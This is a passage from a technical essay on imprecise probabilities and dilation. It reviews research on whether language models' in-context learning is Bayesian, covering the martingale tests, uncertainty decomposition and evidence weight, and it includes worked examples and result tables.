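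The restriction is more reasonable if the set only approximates a precise belief that we haven't fully measured. We can then shrink the set by asking more questions, which also reduces dilation. If the belief itself is imprecise, more questions won't remove the imprecision.

### Three notions of independence

Pedersen and Wheeler blame much of the dispute on the word "independent". For a single distribution, it makes no difference whether we say that learning $B$ leaves the probability of $C$ unchanged, that learning either one leaves the other unchanged, or that the probability of both is the product of their separate probabilities. For credal sets these are three different conditions:

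- $B$ is *epistemically irrelevant* to $C$ if the lower and upper probabilities of $C$ stay the same whether we learn $B$ or "not $B$".
- $B$ and $C$ are *epistemically independent* if each is irrelevant to the other.
- $B$ and $C$ are *completely stochastically independent* if $P(B\cap C)=P(B)P(C)$ in every member of the set.

Each condition is stronger than the one before it, and only the last concerns the individual members of the set. If the last condition holds, no member changes its probability for $C$, so dilation is impossible. Pedersen and Wheeler illustrate the difference with a fat coin that lands heads with probability 0.3, tails with 0.3 and on its edge with 0.4. An announcer reports heads as black and tails as white, and reports an edge as either colour for reasons we don't know. The range for black is 0.3–0.7 on each of two tosses, and hearing one report may leave the range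 for the other unchanged. But the announcer's choice of colour on the second toss might depend on the first, so some members of the set make the reports dependent.

In the rain example, the coin and the announcement are each completely independent of the rain. Whether we hear "match" or "no match", each member keeps its own $p$ for rain, because a fair coin is as likely to match wet weather as dry. But the coin and the announcement are independent of each other only in the member at $p=0.5$, so the coin's independence from the rain doesn't make it independent of the announcement. Oddly, the announcement therefore changes our belief about the coin, which we understood well, but not our belief about the weather, which we didn't.

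Pedersen and Wheeler agree with Joyce that the coin and the announcement are dependent, but with White that the announcement can be irrelevant to our estimate for the coin. In a credal set, one event can be irrelevant to a second even when the second is relevant to the first. Pedersen and Wheeler can therefore build a model in which "match" leaves the probability of heads at 0.5 even though seeing heads dilates the probability of a match. They call dilation *proper* when the model correctly represents what we know about how the events interact, and *improper* when it doesn't. Their clear case of proper dilation is Walley's two tosses with an unknown connection.

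The reconciliation works only because their model sets the probability of heads given a match to 0.5 directly, instead of deriving it from the two independent events. If every member of the set kept the events independent and also gave heads a probability of 0.5 given a match, the probability of rain would again have to be exactly 0.5, as White's argument requires. They present the model mainly as proof that credal sets can represent both intuitions, and defend its rationality with a betting game. In the game, a second coin of unknown bias replaces the rain, and in each round with a match we guess how the coins landed, winning or losing one euro. If we choose each guess by tossing another fair coin, our expected loss is zero whatever the bias.

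This is good advice for playing the game, but it doesn't support 0.5 as a belief. Randomising protects a player who has no opinion just as well. Someone who thought heads had a probability of 0.5 after a match would consider it equally good to guess heads every time. If the second coin landed heads only 20% of the time, a player who did that would lose 60 cents on average in every round with a match.

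### When the widening is warranted

Dilation happens only when evidence bears on a claim through some other factor, and we know too little about that factor to say whether the evidence supports the claim or counts against it. In the coin example that factor is the weather, and in Walley's it is the unknown connection between the tosses. A more familiar case is a witness of unknown honesty. Suppose a witness sees a fair coin land and reports the result correctly with probability $r$. By the same arithmetic as before, the probability of heads is $r$ after a report of heads and $1-r$ after a report of tails.

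If the witness might be a reliable observer or a habitual liar, with $r$ anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, either report widens our probability of heads from 0.5 to 0.1–0.9. This widening is warranted because the report may well be strong evidence, and we can't tell in which direction. If we know that the witness does no worse than chance, $r$ runs from 0.5 to 0.9. A report of heads then gives a range of 0.5–0.9, and a report of tails gives 0.1–0.5. Both ranges are wider than the original point, but every member of the set agrees that the report doesn't count against what it asserts, so there is no dilation. If we know that the witness never saw the coin and picks a side at random, $r$ is 0.5 in every member and our probability should stay at 0.5. It would be a mistake for a person, or a language model with the report in its prompt, to widen the interval after such a report.

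Whether evidence causes dilation also depends on the prior range for the claim. The same uncertainty about a source can dilate a precise belief but narrow one that was already vague, as it did for the two distributions with weak correlations after "not $B$". So before judging whether an interval should have widened, we need to know how wide it was and how the distributions that assigned the claim different probabilities would update on the evidence.

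Warranted dilation is often temporary, since evidence about the source can undo it. Suppose we check the witness's reports of eight earlier tosses and find all eight correct. With Walley's model and $s=2$, the range for $r$ becomes 0.8–1. The same report of heads that had left the probability of heads at 0.1–0.9 now puts it at 0.8–1, although we have learned nothing more about the toss.

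## Does uncertainty fall as a prompt holds more examples?

A list of past observations or solved problems in a prompt lets a language model learn about the source of those examples. The most direct test is to lengthen the list and measure the model's implicit uncertainty again. Whether the percentages a model states also change is a separate question. Uncertainty fell in most of these experiments, but it is harder to say whether it fell as fast as it should have, and researchers disagree about which kind of uncertainty fell.

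### Implicit Bayesian inference

A prompt can list tosses of a coin that no training text ever mentioned, and a language model will still adjust its predictions. Sang Michael Xie and colleagues proposed an explanation in 2021. Training text comes from many kinds of source, such as recipes, match reports and exam papers, and a model that predicts it well has to infer from the opening of a passage what kind of text will follow. Examples in a prompt would then act as clues about the task at hand. If $\theta$ stands for the task, $D$ for the examples and $x$ for a new question, the model's prediction would be

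$$p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid D)\,d\theta$$

One hypothesis is that in-context learning is implicit Bayesian inference. The prior $p(\theta)$ would come from the mixture of tasks in the training text. If so, more examples should concentrate the posterior $p(\theta\mid D)$ and remove epistemic uncertainty, leaving only aleatoric uncertainty.

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, can learn to become less uncertain as a prompt holds more examples, if they are trained to do so. *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context* (2026) describes "prior-data fitted networks", which are trained on simulated datasets from a chosen prior to turn a list of examples into an approximate posterior prediction. In its review of earlier work, *Learning Source Structure* (2026) reports that sufficiently capable transformers track the Bayesian answer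 on the families of functions they were trained on, but depart from it on other families. An ordinary language model's training text doesn't come from a prior that anyone has specified, so the model's behaviour has to be tested.

### The martingale property

A Bayesian reader can't learn anything from data that the reader has made up. Suppose a prompt lists ten tosses, seven of them heads. With a uniform prior, the next toss lands heads with probability 8/12, or 2/3. Now let the reader invent an eleventh toss using that probability and add it to the list. The prediction for the twelfth toss becomes 9/13 if the invented toss is heads and 8/13 if it is tails, which averages to

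$$\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot\tfrac{9}{13}+\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{8}{13}=\tfrac{2}{3}$$

In general, the prediction for the next observation must equal the prediction for any later one, averaged over whatever the reader might invent in between:

$$p(Z_{n+1}=z\mid z_{1:n})=p(Z_{n+k}=z\mid z_{1:n})\quad\text{for every } k$$

This is the *martingale property*. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) uses it to test the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. In the paper's example, a company has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a drug trial. It has a language model fill in the missing results many times, then uses the average to decide whether to continue the trial. If the model lacks the martingale property, its prediction for a patient can depend on whether it fills in that patient first or last, although the order of patients carries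 no information. The paper calls such a shift an "introspective hallucination", because the model's predictions change in response to its own outputs, without any new data.

A model that fails a test of the martingale property isn't a Bayesian learner for data whose order doesn't matter, but passing doesn't show that a model uses the evidence. A model that gives heads a probability of 0.5 whatever the prompt contains satisfies the property exactly. To fully agree with some Bayesian learner, a model must satisfy *exchangeability*, meaning that it gives every ordering of the same data the same joint probability. Exchangeability implies the martingale property, but the martingale property doesn't guarantee exchangeability.

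### Epistemic uncertainty from sampled continuations

As the example of two tosses and forty showed, the probability of the next toss can't reveal epistemic uncertainty, but generated continuations of the list can. If a reader is unsure of the coin's rate, each generated head makes the next head more likely, so some continuations contain mostly heads and others mostly tails. If the reader is sure that the coin is fair, nearly every continuation contains close to half heads. Falck and colleagues therefore generated many continuations, calculated the share of heads in each, and measured epistemic uncertainty as the range of the middle half of these shares.

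Their models date from 2020 to 2023: two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. The data came from three simple sources. One was a coin that landed heads 30%, 50% or 70% of the time. Another was a normal distribution with a variance of 1. The third was a list of patients, described in words, in which 70% of those with a symptom and 30% of those without it had a disease.

When the prompt listed 50 coin tosses and the models generated 25 more, most models stayed within the 95% range for a Bayesian reader, though GPT-4 fell outside it at two of the three rates. When the models generated 100 tosses, more models fell outside the range. On the main set of normally distributed numbers, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and GPT-3.5 deviated in other settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed on the patient records.

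Long continuations are a demanding test because, as Falck and colleagues point out, small lapses accumulate. A model that departs from Bayesian prediction on 1% of tosses has a 22% chance of at least one lapse in 25 tosses and a 63% chance in 100. So I give more weight to the failures on short continuations.

They measured how uncertainty changed with the number of tosses in the prompt only for a fair coin, because that was the only setting where every model roughly satisfied the martingale property. Uncertainty fell more slowly than Bayes' rule requires for Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when the prompt held few tosses. The larger GPT-3 and Mistral-7B came closer to the Bayesian curve but didn't match it. Caution about the evidence doesn't explain the slow fall, because a model that counted each toss as, say, half an observation would be more uncertain throughout,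 but its uncertainty would still fall at the normal rate.

A fall in this measure is, by itself, only weak evidence of learning. Each continuation was half as long as the list of tosses, so longer lists had longer continuations, in which the share of heads varies less even without learning. After $n$ tosses, the share of heads in a Bayesian predictor's continuations has a variance of about $0.75/n$, of which $0.5/n$ comes from chance and only $0.25/n$ from uncertainty about the rate. A model that always predicted a fair coin and learned nothing would show a spread 18% below the Bayesian one, but falling at exactly the same rate. Falls slower than the Bayesian rate are therefore more informative than falls that match it, because they rule out exact Bayesian inference in the models that show them, though not a rough version of it.

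### Recent tosses count for more

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, reached a more favourable conclusion from open models, most of them with 8 billion parameters or fewer. They measured the probabilities the models gave to "heads" and "tails" after 50 differently worded prompts. Every model began with a bias towards heads. Stating the coin's true rate did little to change this in models without instruction tuning (training that teaches a model to follow requests), which mostly gave heads 60–80% whatever rate was stated. Listing actual tosses worked better. Three tosses noticeably improved Llama-3.1-8B's predictions, although a gap remained after 100.

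To see how the models updated, Gupta and colleagues listed 50 tosses from a coin that landed heads 75% of the time, followed by 50 from a coin that landed heads 25% of the time. Ordinary Bayesian counting described the predictions poorly. A version with forgetting fitted better, and in some cases almost perfectly. It keeps a count $\alpha$ for heads and $\beta$ for tails, and shrinks both by a factor $\gamma$ before adding each new toss:

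$$\alpha\leftarrow\gamma\alpha+1[\text{heads}],\qquad \beta\leftarrow\gamma\beta+1[\text{tails}]$$

The prediction is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. With $\gamma=1$, every toss keeps its full weight. With a smaller $\gamma$, the total count approaches $1/(1-\gamma)$ as the list grows, which limits how many tosses' worth of evidence the model's belief can reflect.

| Model | $\gamma$, without instruction tuning | Ceiling in tosses | $\gamma$, with instruction tuning | Ceiling in tosses |
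|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 8.4 | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.49 | 2.0 | 0.31 | 1.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 3.2 | 0.91 | 11.2 |

Gupta and colleagues call this discount slight and blame most of the models' errors on bad priors. I think the fitted values count against that reading. A model whose evidence never amounts to more than 11 tosses stops becoming surer of the coin's rate early in a list of 100. The experiment may exaggerate the forgetting, though, because the coin changed halfway through, and a Bayesian who suspected such a change would also give old tosses less weight.

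A model that forgets in this way passes the martingale test. Once the counts reach their ceiling, a new toss moves the predicted probability of heads from $p$ to $\gamma p+(1-\gamma)$ if it is heads and to $\gamma p$ if it is tails. Weighted by their predicted probabilities, these average to $p$. But the order of the tosses matters, so the predictions aren't exchangeable, and the updates don't shrink as evidence accumulates. If such a model generated its own tosses for long enough, its prediction would wander until it settled near all heads or all tails, so its continuations would differ widely however many real tosses came first. This might be why uncertainty fell too slowly in some of the models that Falck and colleagues tested, but that is a conjecture.

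*BayesBench* (2026) gave models 100 coin tosses, one per conversation turn, and compared their probability of heads with the exact Bayesian value. The predictions moved in the right direction, more clearly in larger models. Smaller models often stayed too close to 0.5, while larger ones frequently went too far towards 0 or 1. But the models were told to predict the next flip, so Wagner and Abend's objection applies here: the extreme values may reflect a good guessing strategy rather than overconfidence about the coin.

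### A model's own answers as evidence

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied the martingale test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They told two models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, to answer the same question many times in a row, with every earlier answer kept in the context. These answers contain no new information about the question, so the average probability of each option should have stayed the same. On a commonsense question, Llama's probabilities instead drifted over roughly the first five answers and then levelled off.

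The drift shrank when the researchers added a few "seed answers" to the prompt, which they had sampled beforehand by asking the question in the normal way. Fine-tuning the model so that its early predictions matched its later ones also reduced the drift.

The stable probabilities weren't always better. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, Llama was right 78% of the time when asked directly, but only 50% when Kim and colleagues averaged a long run of its answers without seeds. Five seed answers brought accuracy back to 78% but raised the calibration error from 0.107 to 0.197. The error fell below its original level, to 0.067, only after fine-tuning, again with five seeds. Kim and colleagues therefore treat the martingale property as a necessary condition for Bayesian inference but not a guarantee of calibration.

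### From four examples to 240

Coins allow exact comparisons, but people more often use examples to show a model how to do a task. In *Uncertainty Unveiled*, Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2025) studied this use of examples with Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B-v0.2 and Qwen1.5-7B, none of which had been instruction-tuned. The easy tasks were sorting news stories by topic (AG News), judging whether a film review was positive (SST-2) and answering commonsense questions (CommonsenseQA). The hard tasks were logic puzzles about the order of three, five or seven objects.

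For each test question they drew a random set of solved examples and generated ten candidate answers, then added up the probability of each answer option. They repeated this with six sets of examples, averaged the results, and took the entropy of the average as total uncertainty. The table gives the percentage of questions on which Llama's uncertainty fell or rose noticeably compared with a prompt of four examples. (On the remainder it hardly changed.)

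| Task | Examples | Fell | Rose | Examples | Fell | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 8 | 66.8 | 30.5 | 128 | 90.8 | 8.7 |
| SST-2 | 8 | 71.7 | 20.3 | 128 | 92.1 | 5.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 8 | 62.2 | 26.2 | 128 | 81.2 | 16.6 |
| Three objects | 20 | 45.6 | 44.8 | 240 | 62.3 | 34.5 |
| Five objects | 20 | 58.4 | 33.2 | 240 | 83.8 | 13.1 |
| Seven objects | 20 | 48.4 | 48.8 | 240 | 83.3 | 15.3 |

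On the easy tasks, average entropy dropped quickly with the first examples and only slightly after that. On the puzzles, it barely moved until the prompt held hundreds of examples. At 80 examples, though, uncertainty had already fallen on 74% of questions in the puzzles with five objects. In those with three objects, it had fallen on 40% of questions and risen on 47%.

Some of these rises may be justified, because a Bayesian reader becomes less sure after surprising evidence, but the accuracy results suggest that many were not. On the three-object puzzles with 80 examples, questions whose uncertainty rose were associated with a loss of 10.8 percentage points in accuracy, while those whose uncertainty fell were associated with a gain of only 2.0. On AG News with 128 examples, the loss was only 0.4 points. The results show that uncertainty usually fell as accuracy rose, but not whether it fell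 by the right amount, because nobody knows the correct posterior for tasks like these.

The effect also varied between models. On the puzzles, Qwen1.5-7B was sometimes as confident and accurate with 10 examples as with 240. The larger Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B were less uncertain throughout and still benefited from more examples.

Wang and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the models. Before a model outputs probabilities, it gives each option a raw score, and they argue that more examples raise the right option's score and widen its lead over the others. Only the lead affects the probabilities, because adding the same amount to every score leaves them unchanged. The explanation fits only some of their cases. On CommonsenseQA, Llama's highest score rose from 25.0 to 28.0 between 4 and 128 examples, but the average lead narrowed from 2.86 to 2.53. The lead did widen for Qwen1.5 on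 that task, and Llama's widened from 0.51 to 0.77 on the three-object puzzles.

### Repeated and diverse examples

A prompt with 128 examples is longer than one with 4, and it also contains more information. To find out whether the length or the information mattered, Wang and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on AG News and the five-object puzzles. They compared prompts that repeated the same 4 or 10 examples many times with prompts full of different examples. Only the prompts with different examples reduced the average entropy of the answers.

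This result agrees with Bayes' rule, because a copy adds no evidence to the original. A model that counted each copy as new evidence would have become more certain. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) ran a related control in 240 simulated cases, replacing one report with a new one, a word-for-word copy or a paraphrase. With new reports, the answers of two models, Opus and Sol, moved by 1.00 times the exact amount. Their answers after a copy and after a paraphrase differed by at most 0.0006, where the correct difference is zero, so the models did not count rewording as new evidence.

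Ordinary text shows a similar limit. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) measured how much models disagree about the next token as they see more of the preceding text. For three pairs of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models, disagreement shrank substantially over roughly the first 16 tokens, then changed relatively little up to 32,768. The paper uses "epistemic" for the whole gap between a model's predictions and the true probabilities of the next token. Disagreement reveals only part of that gap, because models can share the same mistake.

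### Which part is epistemic?

Wang and colleagues attribute the fall in total uncertainty mainly to epistemic uncertainty. Whether that is right depends on a disputed definition. If $p_j$ is the model's distribution over answers after reading the $j$-th of $L$ sets of examples, and $\bar p$ is the average of these distributions, then

$$H[\bar p]=\underbrace{\frac1L\sum_{j} H[p_j]}_{\text{within sets}}+\underbrace{H[\bar p]-\frac1L\sum_{j} H[p_j]}_{\text{between sets}}$$

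The within-set part is the average uncertainty that remains after the model reads a set. The between-set part measures how much the answer depends on which set the model read. Wang and colleagues, following a 2024 paper by Chen Ling and colleagues, call the within-set part epistemic and the between-set part aleatoric.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues argue that Ling's labels are reversed. They define epistemic uncertainty as the uncertainty an experiment can reduce, and here the experiment is supplying examples. The within-set part persists whichever set the model reads, so it should count as aleatoric. The between-set part is the information gained from the examples, so it is reducible by definition and should count as epistemic. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, also lists suitable examples in the prompt among the ways to reduce epistemic uncertainty.

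A question with two possible answers shows what the two parts measure. Suppose a model reads six sets of examples, one at a time:

| Model's answer after each set | Total (bits) | Within sets | Between sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% on each answer, every time | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 95% on A after three sets, 95% on B after the other three | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 95% on A, every time | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |

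In the top row, the examples have no effect. In the middle row, the model is confident each time, but its answer depends on which examples happened to be drawn. A person who had too few examples and trusted them too much would behave the same way. Calling that dependence aleatoric is misleading, because larger sets of examples could remove it.

I agree with Nguyen-Hien and colleagues about the definition, but swapping the two labels does not correct Wang's results. The swap would imply that more examples mainly removed aleatoric uncertainty, which no amount of data can remove, and a logic puzzle with one right answer has no aleatoric uncertainty. A finite set of examples doesn't fully determine the task, so within-set entropy combines aleatoric uncertainty with everything the model still doesn't know about the task after reading the set. Wang and colleagues are probably right that examples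 reduced the model's ignorance of the task on the puzzles, though their formula doesn't isolate it. On AG News, where a story may belong to two topics, some of the remaining uncertainty could be aleatoric.

Their other findings are easier to interpret without the labels. The main fall means that the model became surer of its answer after reading any one set of examples. On the seven-object puzzles, what they call a rise in Llama's aleatoric uncertainty means that its answers came to depend more on which examples it had read. They attribute such rises to noise in long inputs, but a model that starts to use its examples moves from the top row of the table to the middle one, which would also produce a rise. In Qwen2.5-14B the between-set part fell slightly at first and then grew beyond 80 examples, while in Qwen2.5-32B it kept falling. The comparison of repeated and diverse examples used the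 within-set part, and its result doesn't depend on what we call that part.

### Epistemic uncertainty that rises first

Qchohi and Rossi (2026), in *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization*, found a case in which epistemic uncertainty grew with the first few examples. They didn't use a general language model. They trained a small six-layer transformer from scratch on arithmetic of the form

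$$z=ax+by \pmod p$$

where the result is the remainder after division by $p$. Each prompt listed examples of $x$, $y$ and $z$, and the network had to work out the hidden numbers $a$ and $b$ in order to answer a new case. Training prompts held 32 examples, and Qchohi and Rossi then tested the network with between 1 and 32.

They sampled many versions of the network's weights from an approximate posterior. They measured aleatoric uncertainty as the average entropy of the individual versions' predictions, and epistemic uncertainty as the disagreement between versions. As in the work of Liang and colleagues, "epistemic" here refers to uncertainty about the network's weights, not about the source of the data. As examples were added, accuracy rose steadily, and aleatoric uncertainty fell and then levelled off. Epistemic uncertainty rose at first and then dropped sharply. Two methods of sampling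 weights produced this pattern, so it is unlikely to be an artifact of either.

The arithmetic may explain why. If $p$ is prime, one example leaves $p$ possible pairs of $a$ and $b$, and for nearly every new case these pairs give each possible answer exactly once. A predictor that treats all pairs as equally likely should therefore spread the probability evenly over the answers. If every version of the network does this, the versions don't disagree, and the formula counts all the uncertainty as aleatoric, even though a second suitable example would determine $a$ and $b$ and remove that uncertainty. As examples accumulate, the versions begin to favor particular answers, but not always the same ones at first, so disagreement grows before it shrinks. The rows in the table above show the same sequence, with sets of examples in place of versions of the network.

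Qchohi and Rossi say that their result doesn't contradict the rule that uncertainty about the weights shrinks with more training data. The examples in a prompt change only the question that the different versions of the model answer, not the weights or the posterior over them.

### Bounding the two parts with invented questions

Jayasekera, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning*, offer an alternative that keeps the examples fixed and needs no sampling of weights. They use the standard labels, so aleatoric uncertainty is what would remain if we knew the task $\theta$. We can't tell a language model the true $\theta$, but we can add further questions $Z$ to the prompt, with answers $U$ that the model generates itself, and see how uncertain it then is about the original question. The average entropy that remains is

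$$V_a(Z)=\mathbb{E}_{U}\big[H[\,p(y\mid x,U,Z,D)\,]\big]$$

For a Bayesian reader, $V_a$ is an upper bound on the aleatoric uncertainty, because a few more answers give at most as much information as $\theta$ itself would. Subtracting $V_a$ from the total uncertainty therefore gives a lower bound on the epistemic part. Jayasekera and colleagues search for the questions that minimize $V_a$, which brings both bounds closer to the true values.

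For example, if a coin lands heads once in two tosses and the prior over its probability of heads is uniform, the next toss has a total entropy of one bit.

| Imagined tosses added | Aleatoric part, at most (bits) | Epistemic part, at least (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| No limit (true values) | 0.84 | 0.16 |

The reader learns nothing about the coin from the imagined tosses. Individual predictions move towards heads or tails, but their average stays at 0.5 by the martingale property. The method uses the size of these movements to measure how much the reader could still learn.

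A language model without the martingale property has no such guarantee. Jayasekera and colleagues reduce the problem by averaging the model's predictions over several orders of the examples and rejecting any added questions that shift the average prediction by more than a small amount. On synthetic data, the resulting estimates behaved much like those of a Bayesian model. The bounds remain approximate, and a low estimate of epistemic uncertainty can mean that the search didn't find informative questions.

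Chung, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning*, used this method to check whether aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty respond to different causes. Giving some of the examples wrong labels should raise aleatoric uncertainty, because the data become noisier, and asking about a case unlike any of the examples should raise epistemic uncertainty. In large models, each change mainly affected the intended type of uncertainty. In smaller models, both types changed in every test. Qchohi and Rossi also found that random labels in the prompt raised both types in their small network.

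## How much evidence a model's belief is worth

As the example of two tosses and forty showed, a prediction can stay at 50% while uncertainty about the coin's rate narrows, so that each new toss changes the prediction less. It is less clear whether a language model's predictions also become harder to change as evidence accumulates.

### The balance of evidence and its amount

In *The Weight of Arguments*, a 1921 chapter that Cambridge University Press has put online (2012), the economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished the balance of evidence from its amount. A probability depends on the balance between favourable and unfavourable evidence, so new evidence that doesn't change this balance doesn't change the probability. But every relevant piece of evidence adds to the total amount, which Keynes called the weight of an argument, even if it makes us less sure, as a tail after ten heads might.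 Keynes remained "uncertain as to how much importance to attach to it".

The philosopher Brian Skyrms later defined *resilience*, which measures how well a probability holds up against new information. We choose a set of things we might learn, find the one that would change the probability most, and subtract the size of that change from 1. Suppose we start by treating every rate of heads for a coin as equally credible, and we might learn the results of the next sixteen tosses. Before any tosses, sixteen heads would raise the probability of heads from 0.50 to 0.94, so its resilience is 0.56. After 32 heads in 64 tosses, sixteen more heads would raise it only from 0.50 to 0.60, so its resilience is 0.90.

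A belief can also be resilient with no evidence behind it. If someone obeys an order to treat a coin as fair whatever happens, their belief has a resilience of 1. High resilience therefore doesn't show that a belief's firmness is justified.

### Human confidence and sample size

Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky found in 1992 that people respond more to the balance of evidence, which they called its strength, than to its amount, which they called its weight. Tversky (1992) explains in *Decision Under Conflict* that people who read a letter of recommendation attend to its warmth but not enough to its writer's credibility.

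An earlier report, Tversky (1990), in *Decision Under Conflict*, includes a draft of the study. Sixteen students imagined spinning a coin that lands on one side three times out of five, without knowing which side. They then looked at samples of spins and gave the probability that the coin favoured heads. If the two sides are equally likely to be the favoured one, the correct odds after $h$ heads and $t$ tails are $(3/2)^{h-t}$ to 1. Only the difference between heads and tails matters, so four of the samples had the same correct answer:

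| Heads and tails | Correct probability | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 0 | 88% | 92.5% |
| 7 and 2 | 88% | 77% |
| 11 and 6 | 88% | 64.5% |
| 19 and 14 | 88% | 60% |

The students were slightly overconfident after a small, lopsided sample and far too cautious after a large, nearly even one. In the draft's regression, the coefficient was 1.0 for strength and 0.17 for weight, whereas Bayes' rule makes the two equal.

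### Measuring a belief by what moves it

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, tested whether language models take the amount of evidence into account. They distinguish the *content* of a belief, which is the prediction a readout returns now, from its *weight*, which is the number of new observations that prediction is worth. Their prompts describe a coin with an unknown but fixed probability of heads, then set a belief about it in one of four ways:

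- A record lists the outcomes in order.
- A summary gives the numbers of heads and tails.
- A report gives a rate of heads from a source whose past reports were accurate 95% or 55% of the time.
- An instruction tells the model to assume a rate, in its strongest version "regardless of any observations".

The order of the tosses carries no information about the coin, so a record and a summary of the same tosses are the same evidence.

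Li and colleagues measured the model's belief about the coin in two ways. The *continuation*, an implicit measure, is the probability the model gives to heads as the next outcome in the text. The *estimate* is the number the model states when asked for either the expected number of heads in the next 100 tosses or the probability that the next toss lands heads. A Bayesian would give the same prediction in every case.

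They then added new tosses to the prompt, usually sixteen, of which either 4 or 12 were heads. If $\pi$ is the proportion of heads in the original evidence and $\kappa$ the proportion among $m$ new tosses, they fitted the final prediction as

$$p_{\text{post}} = c + a\,\pi + S\,\kappa$$

The slope $a$ shows how much the old evidence still affects the prediction, and $S$ shows how much the new tosses affect it. The weight is their ratio, multiplied by the number of new tosses:

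$$w = m\,\frac{a}{S}$$

We can check this on a Bayesian with a uniform prior who sees 64 tosses and then 16 more. The final prediction is

$$\frac{1+64\pi+16\kappa}{82}$$

so $a=64/82\approx0.78$ and $S=16/82\approx0.20$. The weight is $16\times64/16=64$, which is the number of tosses in the original evidence. The 82 cancels, as would any other factor common to both slopes. If a model reported every prediction at half its true distance from 50%, both slopes would halve and the weight would still be 64.

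Because $w$ compares old evidence with new, a low value can mean that the model gives too little weight to the old evidence or too much to the new.

### The evidence has to reach the readout

Li and colleagues tested nine open-weight models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. In the smaller models, the form of the evidence largely determined which readout it affected. For Llama-3.1-8B, the slope of the continuation on the proportion of heads was 0.74 for a record of 64 tosses but only 0.01 for a reported rate. For the model's estimate of heads in the next 100 tosses, the slope was 0.02 for the record and 0.99 for the report. An experimenter who used only one of these readouts would conclude that one form of evidence had almost no effect on the model.

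Llama's estimate was also very hard to change before it had any evidence. When the prompt contained no earlier tosses or stated rate, new tosses moved the estimate only as much as they would move a prior worth 887 observations. The corresponding figure for Qwen3-8B was about 20.

The gap between the readouts was smaller in larger models. Qwen3.8-27B's estimate followed a record of 64 tosses with a slope of 0.97, the same as a Bayesian's. Answers to the question about the next toss also reflected more of the record, so Li and colleagues used that question for their main comparison.

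### A record and a summary of the same tosses

For that comparison, they paired records and summaries of 64 tosses for which a model had given estimates within two percentage points of each other. They then added the same 16 tosses to both. The table shows the difference between the model's estimate when 12 of the new tosses were heads and its estimate when 4 were.

| Model | Record of 64 | Summary of 64 |
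|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Bayesian | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Only Qwen3-32B revised its belief similarly whether the belief was based on a summary or a record, and it did so by the right amount. Four other models revised the summary-based belief more than the record-based one, while Qwen3.8-27B revised it less. No model's first estimates differed between the two cases, so comparing only those estimates would have missed these differences.

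The weights show the same inconsistency. The next table gives those of the five largest Qwen models, where the correct value is always 64.

| Model | Record, next 100 tosses | Summary, next 100 tosses | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
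| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

The nine models gave 64 tosses the weight of 20 to 53 new ones when shown them as a record, and 9 to 151 when shown them as a summary. Larger models did no better. The weights differed from the correct value of 64 by an average factor of 2.1 in models with up to 32 billion parameters and 2.5 in the three largest. When asked about the next toss, those three gave a record and a summary about equal weight, but at most half the correct weight.

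For a Bayesian who starts with a uniform prior and predicts 50%, weights of 9, 64 and 151 correspond to standard deviations of 0.14, 0.06 and 0.04 for the coin's rate. The models may not represent such a distribution, but the figures show how much uncertainty can vary for the same prediction.

Some of the weights are averages over very different answers. When asked about the next 100 tosses after a summary and sixteen new tosses, Qwen3-235B repeated the summary's proportion in 74% of its answers. In other answers, it combined the old and new counts or used only the new tosses. Its weight of 100 therefore doesn't describe a belief the model held consistently.

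The sample size in a summary also had little effect on the smaller models. When the summary covered 64 tosses instead of 8, its weight changed by a factor of only 0.7 to 3.5 for the question about 100 tosses and 0.8 to 1.7 for the question about the next toss. This resembles the human neglect of sample size that Griffin and Tversky found. The larger models fit that description less well, since the weight rose about fivefold in Qwen3-32B and fifteenfold in Qwen3.8-27B over the same range.

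### Wording and layout

How far a model revises a reported rate can depend as much on the question as on the evidence. After sixteen tosses, Llama-3.1-8B did not revise the rate at all when asked about the next 100 tosses, but it treated the same report as worth 54 observations when asked about the next toss. Changing the question from the next 100 tosses to the next toss reduced the report's weight from 288 observations to 10 in Qwen3-8B and from 77 to 5.5 in Qwen3-32B.

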